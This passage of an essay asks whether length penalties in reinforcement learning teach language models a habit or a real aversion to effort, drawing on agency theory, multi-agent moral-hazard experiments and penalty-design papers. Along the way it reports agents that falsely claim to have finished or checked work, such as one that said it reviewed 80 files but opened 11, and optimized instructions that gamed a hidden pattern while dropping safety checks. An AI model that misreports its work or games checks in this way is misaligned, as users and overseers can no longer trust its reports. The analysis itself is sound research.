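Suppose the designers compute the robot's policy with a cost of 2 per step and later remove the cost. The textbook notes that a policy describes a simple reflex agent, even though the designers used rewards to compute it. If the robot has only the list of moves, removing the cost won't change its behavior, because the list contains no costs. It will keep stepping into the bad exit, for an average result of −0.82. With free steps, it could reach the good exit every time by pushing against the wall until a slip carried it clear, which takes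 five tries on average.

A second robot recalculates its moves using the current step penalty, so it heads for the good exit. A third also recalculates its moves, but it has kept the old penalty of 2 per step in its own preferences. As long as the grid stays the same, nobody could tell the third robot from the first.

| Robot, starting beside the bad exit | Steps become free | Good exit's value also rises to 1.5 | Designers instead move the bad exit far away |
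|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list of moves | Takes the bad exit | Takes the bad exit | Walks to where the bad exit used to be |
| Uses the current cost | Goes to the good exit | Goes to the good exit | Goes to the good exit |
| Has kept the old cost | Takes the bad exit | Turns round and goes to the good exit | Goes to the good exit, now the nearest |

The first robot has a habit, and the third has an aversion in the functional sense. The third will take more steps if the result is worth enough, and at a cost of 2 it starts doing so when the good exit is worth about 1.42. It also adjusts to a new layout, whereas the first repeats a move that no longer saves anything.

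A deployed language model has fixed weights, but it can still do a new calculation for each request, and that calculation could include an estimate of the work ahead. Fixed weights are therefore not enough to show that a model is like the robot with the list. To find out which robot it resembles, researchers have to change the situation and watch what the model does.

### Does a model pursue what training rewarded?

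In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to high-scoring actions, and that the model need not represent the reward or pursue it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not produce reward optimizers by default.

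Turner later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment, such as PPO. GRPO is a variant of PPO, so the argument applies to most of the length penalties described so far. It implies that a penalty of *λ* per token in the training formula does not automatically become a penalty of *λ* inside the model.

That favors the habit reading but doesn't rule out an aversion to effort. Suppose the model compares two methods, picks the shorter one, and gets a high score. Training then makes both the comparison and the short answer more likely. After enough rounds, the model could be looking for ways to save work, even if it never pursued reward.

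The writer Gwern disputes Turner's premise. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. The dispute has limited bearing on effort, because a model that pursued reward itself would have no reason to save tokens once it believed that nobody was deducting points for them. It would behave like the robot that uses the current cost. A lasting aversion would more likely come from a proxy, something that merely correlated with reward during training.

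Researchers have seen agents keep pursuing a proxy for the intended goal in new settings, which they call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still ran to the end of the level, clearing the obstacles on the way and often missing the coin. A model trained with a length penalty could similarly learn to pursue finishing early as a proxy, because shorter correct rollouts earned more reward than longer ones.

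This is a good reply to anyone who takes Turner's argument to mean that no lasting goal can form. But it doesn't show that the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the end of the level, in the sense of being willing to give up something else to get there. A strong habit of moving right, combined with skill at jumping, would look much the same. Nobody offered the agent a choice that would have shown how much it would give up.

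Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a reward function often mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. A length penalty is a clear case. Developers want short rollouts because computing costs money and users dislike waiting, but the formula deducts the same amount whatever the reason. A model that learned to treat short output as an end would keep saving tokens even when the computing was already paid for and the user was happy to wait.

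### Effort in people, avoided and learned

Psychologists have had to separate similar explanations in people. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Wouter Kool and colleagues let participants choose between two options, one of which took more mental control. In one version, people drew cards from two decks. Each card showed a number in one of two colors. People judged whether the number was odd or even if it was in one color, and whether it was above or below five if it was in the other. The color changed often in one deck and rarely in the other, so people had to switch judgments more often when they drew from the first.

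Participants tended to prefer the deck with fewer switches, whether or not they noticed how the decks differed. Across six experiments, the researchers found that a wish to avoid errors or finish sooner could not fully explain this preference. The preference also changed with incentives, as a cost of effort should.

Researchers have not separated these explanations as carefully for language models, and the choice between two lists that Wang and colleagues offered doesn't show whether models were avoiding effort or errors. Demand selection also differs from what a length penalty should teach. People avoided more demanding cards even when the number of cards was the same, while a per-token penalty is the same for a hard step as for an easy one of equal length. The models' aversion to tedium appeared at equal output lengths, so in that respect it looks more like the human effect than the result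 of a per-token penalty. Wang and colleagues also found this aversion surprising because developers train reasoning models in ways that generally make them write more.

Training can also make effort more attractive. In *Learned Industriousness* (1992), Robert Eisenberger reviewed experiments with animals and people and proposed that when reward regularly follows hard work, the sensation of effort becomes slightly rewarding and therefore less unpleasant. The change can carry over to other tasks. In a 1983 experiment by Eisenberger and a colleague, students who had first worked on difficult problems later persisted longer and cheated less than students who had started with easy ones.

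Reinforcement learning on hard problems can similarly reinforce long work, if only the long rollouts reach the right answer. Since Arora and Zanette's penalty discourages long correct answers only on easier questions, one training run could make a model persistent on hard problems and brief on easy ones. That would be consistent with Claude Mythos Preview's preference for difficult tasks, though nobody knows what produced that preference.

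Some of Wang and colleagues' results also fit this picture. More capable models made more tool calls in their free time and covered more topics within a session (correlation 0.56), but on a set task, answering ordinary Quora questions, they wrote about as much as weaker models (0.07). However, developers had trained these models in many different ways. Eisenberger's explanation also depends on a sensation of effort, and nobody has shown that a model has anything that plays that role.

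### Five tests

A habit and an aversion make different predictions in at least five kinds of test.

| Test | If it is a habit | If it is an aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Does brevity spread to untrained tasks? | Mainly to tasks that resemble the training | To long jobs of any kind |
| Does the model plan to save work? | It starts in a short-looking way, even if that leads to more work | It picks the method that takes the least work overall |
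| Does the amount of work matter? | Familiar cues trigger stopping, however much remains | The more work remains, the stronger the pull to stop |
| Does it override instructions? | A clear instruction removes it | An instruction has to matter enough to outweigh it |
| Does it survive when length is free? | It may, until an instruction shifts it | It does, until a large enough benefit outweighs it |

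No published study has tested one model on all five. The evidence comes from different models, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the deployed ones were trained with a length penalty.

A small model that learned shortcuts on math problems also used them on untrained tasks, proofreading and programming. But in Clark and colleagues' experiment, the preference for shorter phrases barely spread beyond phrases like those in training. Ordinary chat answers showed no clear change either. This uneven spread looks more like a set of habits than a general aversion to effort, although larger models might generalize further.

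The penalized model chose a quicker way of counting spelling errors before it began, but training could have reinforced quick openings without teaching it to estimate the total work. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a task in which the approach that is quicker to start takes more tokens overall. For instance, a model scheduling ten meetings could guess a schedule and repair the clashes one at a time, or first write out a table of who is free when. The guess is quicker to start, but the table may take fewer tokens overall. If it does, a model averse to effort should choose the table, while one with a habit of quick openings should guess. Nobody appears to have run a test of this kind.

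The refactoring result is evidence against an aversion to effort. When the method that needed an edit was moved to the end, the penalized model wrote out the whole program, even though it had no less text to copy. Whether an edit remained unfinished seems to have mattered more than how many tokens were left to write.

Models that choose the shorter of two lists to sort are responding in some way to the work ahead, but in those experiments they lost nothing by choosing it. Researchers have not yet measured how much reward a model would give up to avoid extra work. They could offer a model one point for sorting 80 words or a larger number of points for sorting 160, and find the number at which it switches to the longer list. If models trained with a length penalty needed more points to switch than otherwise identical models trained without one, the penalty would have left them with something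 like the third robot's cost of effort. The size of the difference would also indicate whether it was large enough to worry about.

An ordinary request to think step by step restored careful checking on the spelling task, as we would expect from a habit. On the programming task, the penalized model left out code even though the instructions asked for all of it, but the researchers do not report repeating the request in stronger terms. The best evidence for an aversion comes from the deployed Claude agents that stopped after finding that they had not met their user's conditions for stopping, but a length penalty is only one of several possible causes of that behavior.

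Nobody appears to have tested whether models stay brief when researchers tell them that longer answers have no downside. The prompt should only give information, such as that nobody pays for the tokens and that length doesn't affect the score. An instruction to do more, such as "Be thorough", would test obedience instead. The closest existing evidence is from Wang and colleagues' free-writing sessions, but those didn't compare penalized models with unpenalized ones or assign a task that a model could cut short.

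If the brevity persisted, that alone would not prove an aversion, because the robot with the fixed list also took the bad exit after steps became free. Researchers would then have to raise the value of finishing, for example by explaining that someone urgently needs the last part of the job. If the model did more in response, and still more as the stakes rose, it would be acting like the robot that had kept the old cost.

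Even then, a model might ignore the statement that length is not penalized because it learned in training that such statements make no difference. An ordinary length penalty applies regardless of the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 models would make a useful comparison, because the length named in each prompt determined how extra tokens affected the reward. If the L1 models adjusted their length in response to the statement and an ordinary penalized model did not, the ordinary model might never have learned to use that information.

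## Would such an agent shirk in the way agency theory predicts?

Agency theory predicts shirking only when an agent is averse to effort and its effort is hidden. So if tests like these found that a deployed model behaved as if it disliked every extra page of checking, that alone would not make it shirk. If customers could see how much care each job needed and how much the agent took, they could reject careless work.

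### What a token meter leaves out

An AI agent seems unable to shirk unnoticed. The provider counts every token it writes, and a log can list every command it runs, which is more than most employers know about their staff.

But a token count shows how much the agent wrote, not how much the job required. Suppose half of a customer's jobs need 2,000 tokens and half need 6,000, and the customer can't tell which are which. A careful agent uses what each job needs, while a shirking agent always stops at 2,000. If the customer thinks the agent is equally likely to be either kind, a job that comes back after 2,000 tokens has a one-in-three chance of having needed more. Over a hundred jobs, the careful agent would average about 4,000 tokens and the shirking one 2,000, but the customer could use that difference to detect shirking only if they knew the mix of jobs.

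Other actions are easier to verify. The agent that claimed to have gone through 80 files had opened only 11, and a log of its commands would have shown this. The log would not show how closely it examined those 11. Its reasoning might, but customers often can't read it. Somebody also has to read the log, and if that takes as long as the job itself, there is little point in delegating.

### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

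In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why a bonus for one part of a job can worsen a worker's performance on the rest. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but sees only noisy signals of what the worker did, and bases the wage on those signals. In the most useful version of the model, the worker's cost of effort depends only on the total attention supplied, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

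Suppose a factory worker is responsible for both the volume and the quality of output, but the employer can measure only volume. Under a piece rate, moving an hour from quality to volume earns the worker more and takes no extra effort, so the worker should move every hour, however small the piece rate is. On a fixed wage, a worker who is willing to put in eight hours anyway has no reason to favor volume and can divide the time as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer measures volume accurately and workers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for the worker's time.

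Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. The theory also suggests why a magazine might pay freelancers by the word but give its staff reporters a salary.

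A length penalty counts every token, while a grader usually measures thoroughness only in part. The conflict is more direct than in the factory, where the worker neglects quality because volume takes up the time. A model saves tokens just by skipping a check. The theory also predicts that a model trained on such an uneven measure will keep doing what the grader checked and cut what it didn't, whereas a simple aversion to effort would reduce all kinds of work. Greenblatt described agents that skipped the parts of a job that a program can't easily check, which fits the theory's prediction better than a simple aversion to effort.

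Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker dislikes risk, but they point out that their analysis doesn't depend on this. The problem can arise with a risk-neutral worker if the employer's benefit is too hard to measure to serve as the basis for pay. It could therefore arise with an AI model too, even though a model has no income to worry about.

In their model, an employer can draw attention back to a neglected task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Rules can reduce the competing reward. Firms should restrict personal business at work most strictly where they can't measure performance, because there they can't use pay to hold the worker's attention. The equivalent for an agent would be software that won't accept a program until the tests have run. Such a rule works only if the software can verify compliance. Under Greenblatt's rule, the agent had to state in writing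 that it had finished, and that statement was sometimes false.

### What could take the place of a bonus?

In the bonus example, a large enough payment made the worker take care. A deployed model receives no pay, and promising it fifty cents per correct answer made no detectable difference. But in agency theory, the incentive can be anything that the agent pursues and that depends on the result.

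Caring about the result could be enough to keep an agent from shirking. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the worker's personal stake in the work matches the employer's, the best bonus is zero. Developers train models to do what users ask, and a model that strongly pursues a finished job might take care despite an aversion to effort. How well this works depends on how strong that goal is relative to the aversion, which nobody has measured.

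Another proposal, from *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, is to let an assistant earn a stronger model, more reasoning, more memory or wider permissions through verified results. Such a resource counts as an incentive only if the customer can set it, it depends on verified success, and the agent can use it. Encouraging words in a prompt don't meet the first two conditions.

In an experiment with 240 runs across two models and 60 checkable tasks, such wording had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that allocated models and computation to each task raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, but at 4.8 times the cost, so successes per unit of cost fell by almost two-thirds. The higher success rate isn't evidence of motivation, because better equipment improves a worker's results even if the worker tries no harder. The paper also simulates agents that work harder now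 to earn resources later, but it builds that response into them.

A larger token budget would also be an odd reward for a model that is averse to producing tokens. Rewarding a model with wider permissions carries a different risk, because a model that works to gain authority has a reason to seek it in other ways.

### A game in which help costs the helper

Points in a game are easier to study, because researchers can state exactly how many points each action costs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game on Holmström's theory of teams, in which a worker bears the full cost of their effort but receives only a share of what that effort adds. The worker may therefore withhold effort that would benefit the team.

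Two agents each have a case with four options with visible values. In each case, one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2. The option worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8.

Each agent first chooses between two actions. It can answer an easy question about visible values and earn 0.35 points, or give up those points and pay 0.10 to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. An agent that pays for this query can post an anonymous warning. Both agents then make a final choice. A right choice earns an agent 0.15, and each gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly. If the agents pass on and use warnings properly, the first agent's points are:

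| First agent's action | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The agents do best if both query, but an agent that queries alone loses points and helps only its partner. Querying is worthwhile only if an agent is more than 90% sure its partner will query too.

To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant also ran a version with a scripted partner. A query now guaranteed team success, and answering the easy question guaranteed failure. Team success was worth 1 point in total, of which the tested model received a share α. If *k* is the cost of a query, the model should query when

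α > 0.35 + *k*,

because it gives up 0.35 points and pays *k* to gain α. At a query cost of 0.10, it needs a 45% share. Below that boundary, the query still benefits the pair, but the model loses by making it. This is where agency theory predicts shirking.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The table covers the five models in this test, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. "Average error" is the distance between the predicted boundary and the share at which the model started querying more than half the time.

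| Model | Average error | Queries when it would lose 0.05 | Queries when it would gain 0.05 | Queries in all cases where it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | no boundary | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | no boundary | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% |

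Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the self-interested worker in the theory. Their errors differ mostly because they handled ties differently. At an exact tie, Sol queried 69% of the time and Nemotron 3%, and the tested shares near the boundary were 0.05 apart.

Opus 4.8 also switched close to the boundary, and its average error was small, but its behavior departed greatly from the theory. A self-interested worker should become less willing to help as the loss from helping grows. Opus 4.8 queried 15% of the time when doing so would lose it 0.05 points and, according to the reported totals, about 59% of the time when it would lose more.

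Fable 5 helped almost regardless of the cost, even though it correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff, as did Sol, Muse Spark and Opus. In one explanation, it noted that it would earn 0.05 more by not querying, then wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Malenfant interprets such cases as putting safety ahead of the assigned payoff. The word "unsafe" may explain much of this behavior, since developers train models to take safety seriously. Calling the bad option "outdated" instead would test whether the models were as willing to help when safety wasn't mentioned.

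### The full game

Fable behaved very differently when its partner was another agent and nobody guaranteed the result. These are the shares of agents that queried:

| Cost of a query | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

Malenfant compares these figures with a cost of 0.30, where two agents that query earn no more than two that answer their own questions. By that standard, Fable stopped helping far too early. But agency theory assumes that each agent acts in its own interest, and once a query costs more than 0.15, an agent gains by leaving the querying to its partner. The theory therefore predicts that between 0.15 and 0.30 neither agent will query, even though both would benefit if both did. Fable's behavior fits that prediction, while Sol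 and Opus cooperated more than the theory predicts.

Even at zero cost, an agent should query only if its partner is at least 70% likely to query too, and Fable agents queried 56% of the time. Fable may not have calculated this, but the contrast with the scripted version suggests that its generosity there depended on the query being certain to help.

Fable's teams never succeeded at any cost level, but this is weak evidence about cooperation. Only about half of its agents followed the required format at every stage, and the software replaced a missing final answer with the option that had the highest visible value, which was always the unsafe one. Most of the format failures came after the first choice. At zero cost, nearly 98% of Fable's agents either queried or answered the easy question correctly, so the fall in queries reflects the agents' choices rather than format failures.

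In theory, larger teams should shirk more, because one agent that doesn't query can ruin the result for everyone. With ten agents, querying is worthwhile only if each queries about 99% of the time. Opus's query rate fell from 90% in pairs to 15% in groups of ten, as the theory would suggest, but Sol's fell only from 100% to 96%.

In the full game, good results also hid the fact that a model had nearly stopped checking. Malenfant used an automatic method that rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. With the new instructions, the success rate of Muse Spark's teams rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The instructions relied on an unstated pattern in the game, in which the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. A manager who saw only the results would have had no reason to complain until that pattern changed.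 When Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to value, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

### Stated costs and learned costs

Every cost in these experiments was a number in the prompt. The results show that some models respond to stated payoffs much as agency theory predicts, and that others prioritize something else. They don't show that training gave any of the models a private cost of effort. Sol would presumably have made the same choices if the points had stood for something else, such as money.

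The game also barely varied the amount of work. A query and an answer to the easy question each take one short line, so even a model with a strong aversion to producing tokens would have had little reason to choose one over the other.

A modified version of this game could measure a learned cost of effort, as could the choice between sorting 80 words and 160 for different numbers of points. The model would have to read a 50-page document to find its partner's unsafe option. If it had no cost of effort, it should still switch at a share of 0.35 + *k*. If training with a length penalty raised that share by 0.08, the model would be treating the reading as equivalent to losing 0.08 points.

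### When the provider pays

An agent's work can also fall short because the company running it wants to save money, even if the model has no aversion to effort. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a service that secretly chooses which model and how many tokens to use. The customer sees only the quality of the answers and pays the service a share of their value.

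They assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off,

accuracy = *M*(1 − e^(−*rx*)),

where *M* is the model's highest possible accuracy, *r* is how quickly it gets there, and *x* is the number of tokens after an initial stretch that produces no correct answers. If the service keeps a share α and each token costs it *c*, its most profitable budget is

*x* = ln(α*Mr*/*c*) / *r*.

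A larger share pays for more tokens, and at some point it also pays for a better model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to two small Llama models on competition math problems, with the larger model costing four times as much per token. Their formulas imply the following choices:

| Share kept by the service | Model it uses | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | smaller | about 660 | 47% |
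| 0.4 | larger | about 610 | 71% |
| 1.0 | larger | about 800 | 78% |

When the share falls from 0.4 to 0.3, accuracy drops by 24 percentage points, but token use rises. A customer who measured effort by token counts would conclude that the service's effort had increased slightly.

Sreenivas and Larson then let a simple learning program choose the model and the budget to maximize profit. It switched to the larger model at a share of about 0.41, close to the predicted 0.37. The shirking was done by this program, since the language models answered with whatever budget it gave them.

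A suitable contract can limit this kind of shirking. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which a service chooses among three OpenAI models and the customer wants the best one, GPT-4o. The best contract the researchers found pays $0.03 for any answer of at least 250 tokens without inspecting it, and $0.47 for a shorter answer if it passes inspection by a stronger model. This contract left the customer 14% better off than paying on length alone. But it treats length as a sign of the better model, so a service that could pad a cheap model's answers would defeat it.

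The remedy for shirking depends on who bears the cost of effort. If a provider has chosen a small model or a low effort setting, better payment can change that choice, and the model's effort will change with it. If the model itself has a cost of effort, payment can affect it only by giving the provider a reason to change the settings or retrain it. The provider's interests may even conflict with the model's, since a provider that bills by the token loses revenue when its model stops early.

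### Laziness without a cost

Researchers who train teams of simpler agents have long used the word "lazy" for a problem that involves no cost of effort. In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind described pairs of agents trained on a shared reward, in which one learned to do the task and the other to do almost nothing. While the second agent was still unskilled, its attempts got in the first one's way and lowered their shared reward, so training discouraged it from trying.

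Suppose, in an invented example, that the first agent succeeds 80% of the time alone and 60% of the time with a clumsy partner, though two skilled agents would succeed 95% of the time. Training rewards the partner for staying out of the way, so the pair may never reach 95%. The idle agent also shares the credit whenever its teammate succeeds. Malenfant discusses an established remedy for this shared credit, which is to replace an agent's action with an alternative, keep everyone else's the same, and credit the agent only with the difference in the team's reward. An idle agent then earns nothing from its teammate's work. This doesn't solve the problem of the clumsy partner, because its early contribution really is negative.

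Idleness in a team of language models is therefore weak evidence of an aversion to effort. A length penalty could make this idleness worse, though, by giving an agent that contributes little another incentive to write little.

### Where the comparison with a worker breaks down

Employers can limit shirking by having one person check another's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a similar division, in which one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of all errors, independently of each other, only 4% of errors get past both. But two copies of the same model are more alike than two people, and if they skip the same check, the second adds little. A copy that starts afresh with different instructions may still find what the first left out, but it has the same learned dispositions.

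Identical copies also make shirking easier to discover than it is in a human worker, who would remember earlier attempts at the same job. A customer can plant errors in a job, give it to a model a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, and learn how often any copy will miss the errors. The result applies to real jobs only if the model doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test.

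Models also differ from the workers in the standard theory because instructions can change their behavior directly. In the theory, telling a worker to be careful has no effect, since it changes neither the pay nor the cost of care. But a different set of automatically written instructions, from a method that gave credit for queries only when they improved the outcome, made Muse Spark query every time, and its teams succeeded in all three versions of the game. The weights and the payoffs were the same as when it hardly ever queried. Instructions don't always work on long jobs, as Greenblatt found when he told Opus 4.5 to be thorough.

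The biggest difference is that a developer who finds an aversion to effort can try to remove it by retraining the model, while an employer has to offer incentives that outweigh it. But the developer would first have to notice that the model was skipping checks, and a grader that missed this in the original training will reward it again in retraining.

Customers usually can't retrain a commercial model. They depend on a developer that pays for computing, knows more than they do about how it trained the model, and may not lose much when the model skips a check. The relationship between customer and developer fits agency theory well even if the model has no cost of effort.

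## How can a developer reward efficiency without rewarding neglect?

To make a model efficient without teaching it to neglect its work, a developer has to match the penalty for each token to how much the user values the money and waiting time saved by omitting it, and score the work on everything the user asked for. Researchers have published many refinements of the penalty, but the score is harder to improve because somebody has to check the whole job.

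### What should a token cost?

In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) state the goal as the highest average value of

*R* − *λT*,

where *R* is the reward for the task, *T* is the number of tokens and *λ* is the cost of each one. This looks like the flat charge, but here *λ* reflects what tokens really cost and how much the user values the task. If success counts as 1, *λ* is the cost of a token divided by the value of the finished job.

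Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and the user's time is worth $36 an hour (these figures are invented). Waiting then costs the user $200 per million tokens, 20 times as much as the computing.

| Job | Cost of a token | Value of success | Right penalty per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question, user waiting | $0.00021 | $1 | 0.00021 |
| Report, user waiting | $0.00021 | $100 | 0.0000021 |
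| Same report, overnight | $0.00001 | $100 | 0.0000001 |

A penalty that suits the quick question is 2,100 times too heavy for the overnight report, so no single penalty fixed in training can suit both.

Kleinman and colleagues warn that a fixed *λ* penalizes complex tasks too heavily when the reward doesn't reflect their difficulty. A proof and a simple sum both earn a reward of 1, but the proof takes far more tokens and so receives a larger penalty. The proof is usually worth more to the user than the sum, but if it weren't, the larger penalty would be fair.

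Even the right *λ* doesn't help if *R* leaves out part of the job, because work on that part costs tokens and earns nothing.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Most researchers look for a penalty that shortens answers without lowering accuracy, which is easier to measure than what users would pay. A fixed penalty is hard to tune because the model changes as it learns. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, choose a target length instead and let training find the penalty:

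*R* = *r* − *λ* × max(0, *L*/*target* − 1).

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *R* can't go below −1, so length doesn't lower the reward for a wrong answer. Finishing below the target doesn't raise the reward for any answer. With *λ* at 0.1 and a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns 0.8. After each update, *λ* rises if the average answer was longer than the target and falls if it was shorter. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit.

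The researchers compared it with a constant penalty on four sets of competition math problems. The table gives changes from the starting model.

| Model and target | Constant penalty: length, accuracy | Adjusted penalty: length, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, 4,000 tokens | −57.8%, −1.6 points | −62.7%, +0.8 points |
| 4 billion weights, 12,000 tokens | −18.4%, −2.1 points | −26.2%, −1.0 points |
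| 4 billion weights, 8,000 tokens | −38.3%, −5.7 points | −38.4%, −5.5 points |

Adjusting the penalty helped in the first two cases but made almost no difference in the third, where the target was too tight. The method sets the penalty at whatever level meets the target, even if that is far more than saving a token is worth to a user.

The researchers also say that the smaller model cut redundant reflection and kept the necessary reflection. Words such as "recheck" and "wait" fell from 9.4 per answer to 3.7, but answers shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the model used these words about as often per thousand tokens as before. It seems more likely that the model cut everything in proportion than that it selected what to keep.

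Ordinary penalties also apply too early, before the model can do the task, when they may teach it to fail quickly. Moonshot avoided this by adding its penalty late in training. *AALC* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) automates the delay. It divides the model's current accuracy on held-out problems by a target accuracy, raises the result to the power of 128, and uses that number to cap the length penalty. At 95% of the target, the cap is 0.14% of the full penalty. At 99% it is 28%, and at the target the full penalty can apply. The target starts at 100% accuracy and moves toward the best the model has achieved, so the penalty takes full effect only when accuracy stops improving. If accuracy later falls to 95% of the target, the penalty almost disappears.

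A reasoning model with 7 billion weights scored 82.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, using 271 tokens per answer when trained with the length term, and 82.9% using 557 when trained without it. The length term was multiplied by only 0.000001. It probably still had an effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which magnifies tiny differences when every answer in a group is correct.

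The shorter answers contained less verification, fewer subgoals and less explanation. Accuracy on MATH held up, but losing a check that rarely catches an error might barely change accuracy.

Peng and colleagues address the mismatch between difficulty and penalty with a method called decoupled conditional advantage, which calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. They calculate the length advantage by comparing each correct answer only with other correct answers, then multiply it by the group's success rate. If two of eight rollouts are correct, length counts a quarter as much as when all eight are correct.

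| Training of a 1.5-billion-weight model | Average accuracy, tokens | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 68.1%, 6,061 | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| Linear penalty on correct answers | 64.6%, 4,747 | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| Decoupled conditional advantage | 68.5%, 4,908 | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

The linear penalty shortened GSM8K answers the most and lost nine points there, although Peng and colleagues expected a static penalty to be too lenient on easy questions. The linear penalty was used with standard GRPO, while the new method leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from adjusting for difficulty.

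### Charging some steps more than others

All these penalties treat a digression the same as the step that solved the problem. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two with a method called SWAP. They split the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens and measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response, the excess length sets a total penalty, which falls mostly on the steps that raised this probability least.

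For example, an answer 50% longer than the median has a total penalty of 0.5. Suppose it has three steps, and only the last raises the log-probability of the correct answer, by 1. With the method's temperature set to 1 (an invented value), the first two steps each receive 0.21 of the penalty and the last receives 0.08. Steps also receive a reward for progress.

The researchers tested several versions on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The averages cover five math tests.

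| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.7% | 9,775 | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| Progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 | 32.5% | 24.3% |
| Same charge on every step | 49.1% | 2,250 | 25.2% | 20.6% |
| Excess spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Penalizing every step equally hurt accuracy on the hard AIME problems. It also shortened answers far more than the other versions, so the accuracy loss may have come from the strength of the penalty rather than its even spread. Penalizing only excess length, evenly across steps, matched SWAP's average accuracy and scored higher on AIME 2025. SWAP's targeting of the weakest steps mainly saved tokens.

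SWAP's measure could encourage neglect. A check that confirms a correct result barely changes the probability of the correct answer, so the measure counts it as waste and assigns it a large share of any penalty. The measure protects only the checks that catch an error, but checking is useful because nobody knows in advance which checks those will be.

ARLCP, a method from *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), penalizes reflection more directly. It counts words such as "wait" and "hmm" and applies Arora and Zanette's kind of penalty to both this count and the total length. The count also determines how much weight each penalty gets, because Yu, Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign of how complex the problem is.

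They justify this partly by showing that wrong answers to AIME problems contain more words like "wait" than correct ones. But these words, like length, may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, and "wait" can also mark where a model catches a mistake. *DLER*, a paper from Nvidia, takes nearly the opposite approach by making it easier for training to reinforce such words.

### How much of the improvement comes from the penalty?

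Compared with the models they started from, the methods look very successful.

| Method | Weights | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLCP | 1.5 billion | −53.1% | +5.8 points |
| ARLCP | 7 billion | −35.0% | +2.7 points |
| SWAP | 1.5 billion | −64.3% | +5.7 points |
| SWAP | 7 billion | −50.8% | +2.6 points |
| Decoupled conditional advantage | 1.5 billion | −25.8% | +3.5 points |

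The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different training data and tests. The accuracy gains also include the benefit of extra reinforcement learning on math. For the last method, training without a length penalty accounted for 3.1 of the 3.5 points gained, but only about a third of the tokens saved. In that experiment, the penalty made answers shorter but barely more accurate.

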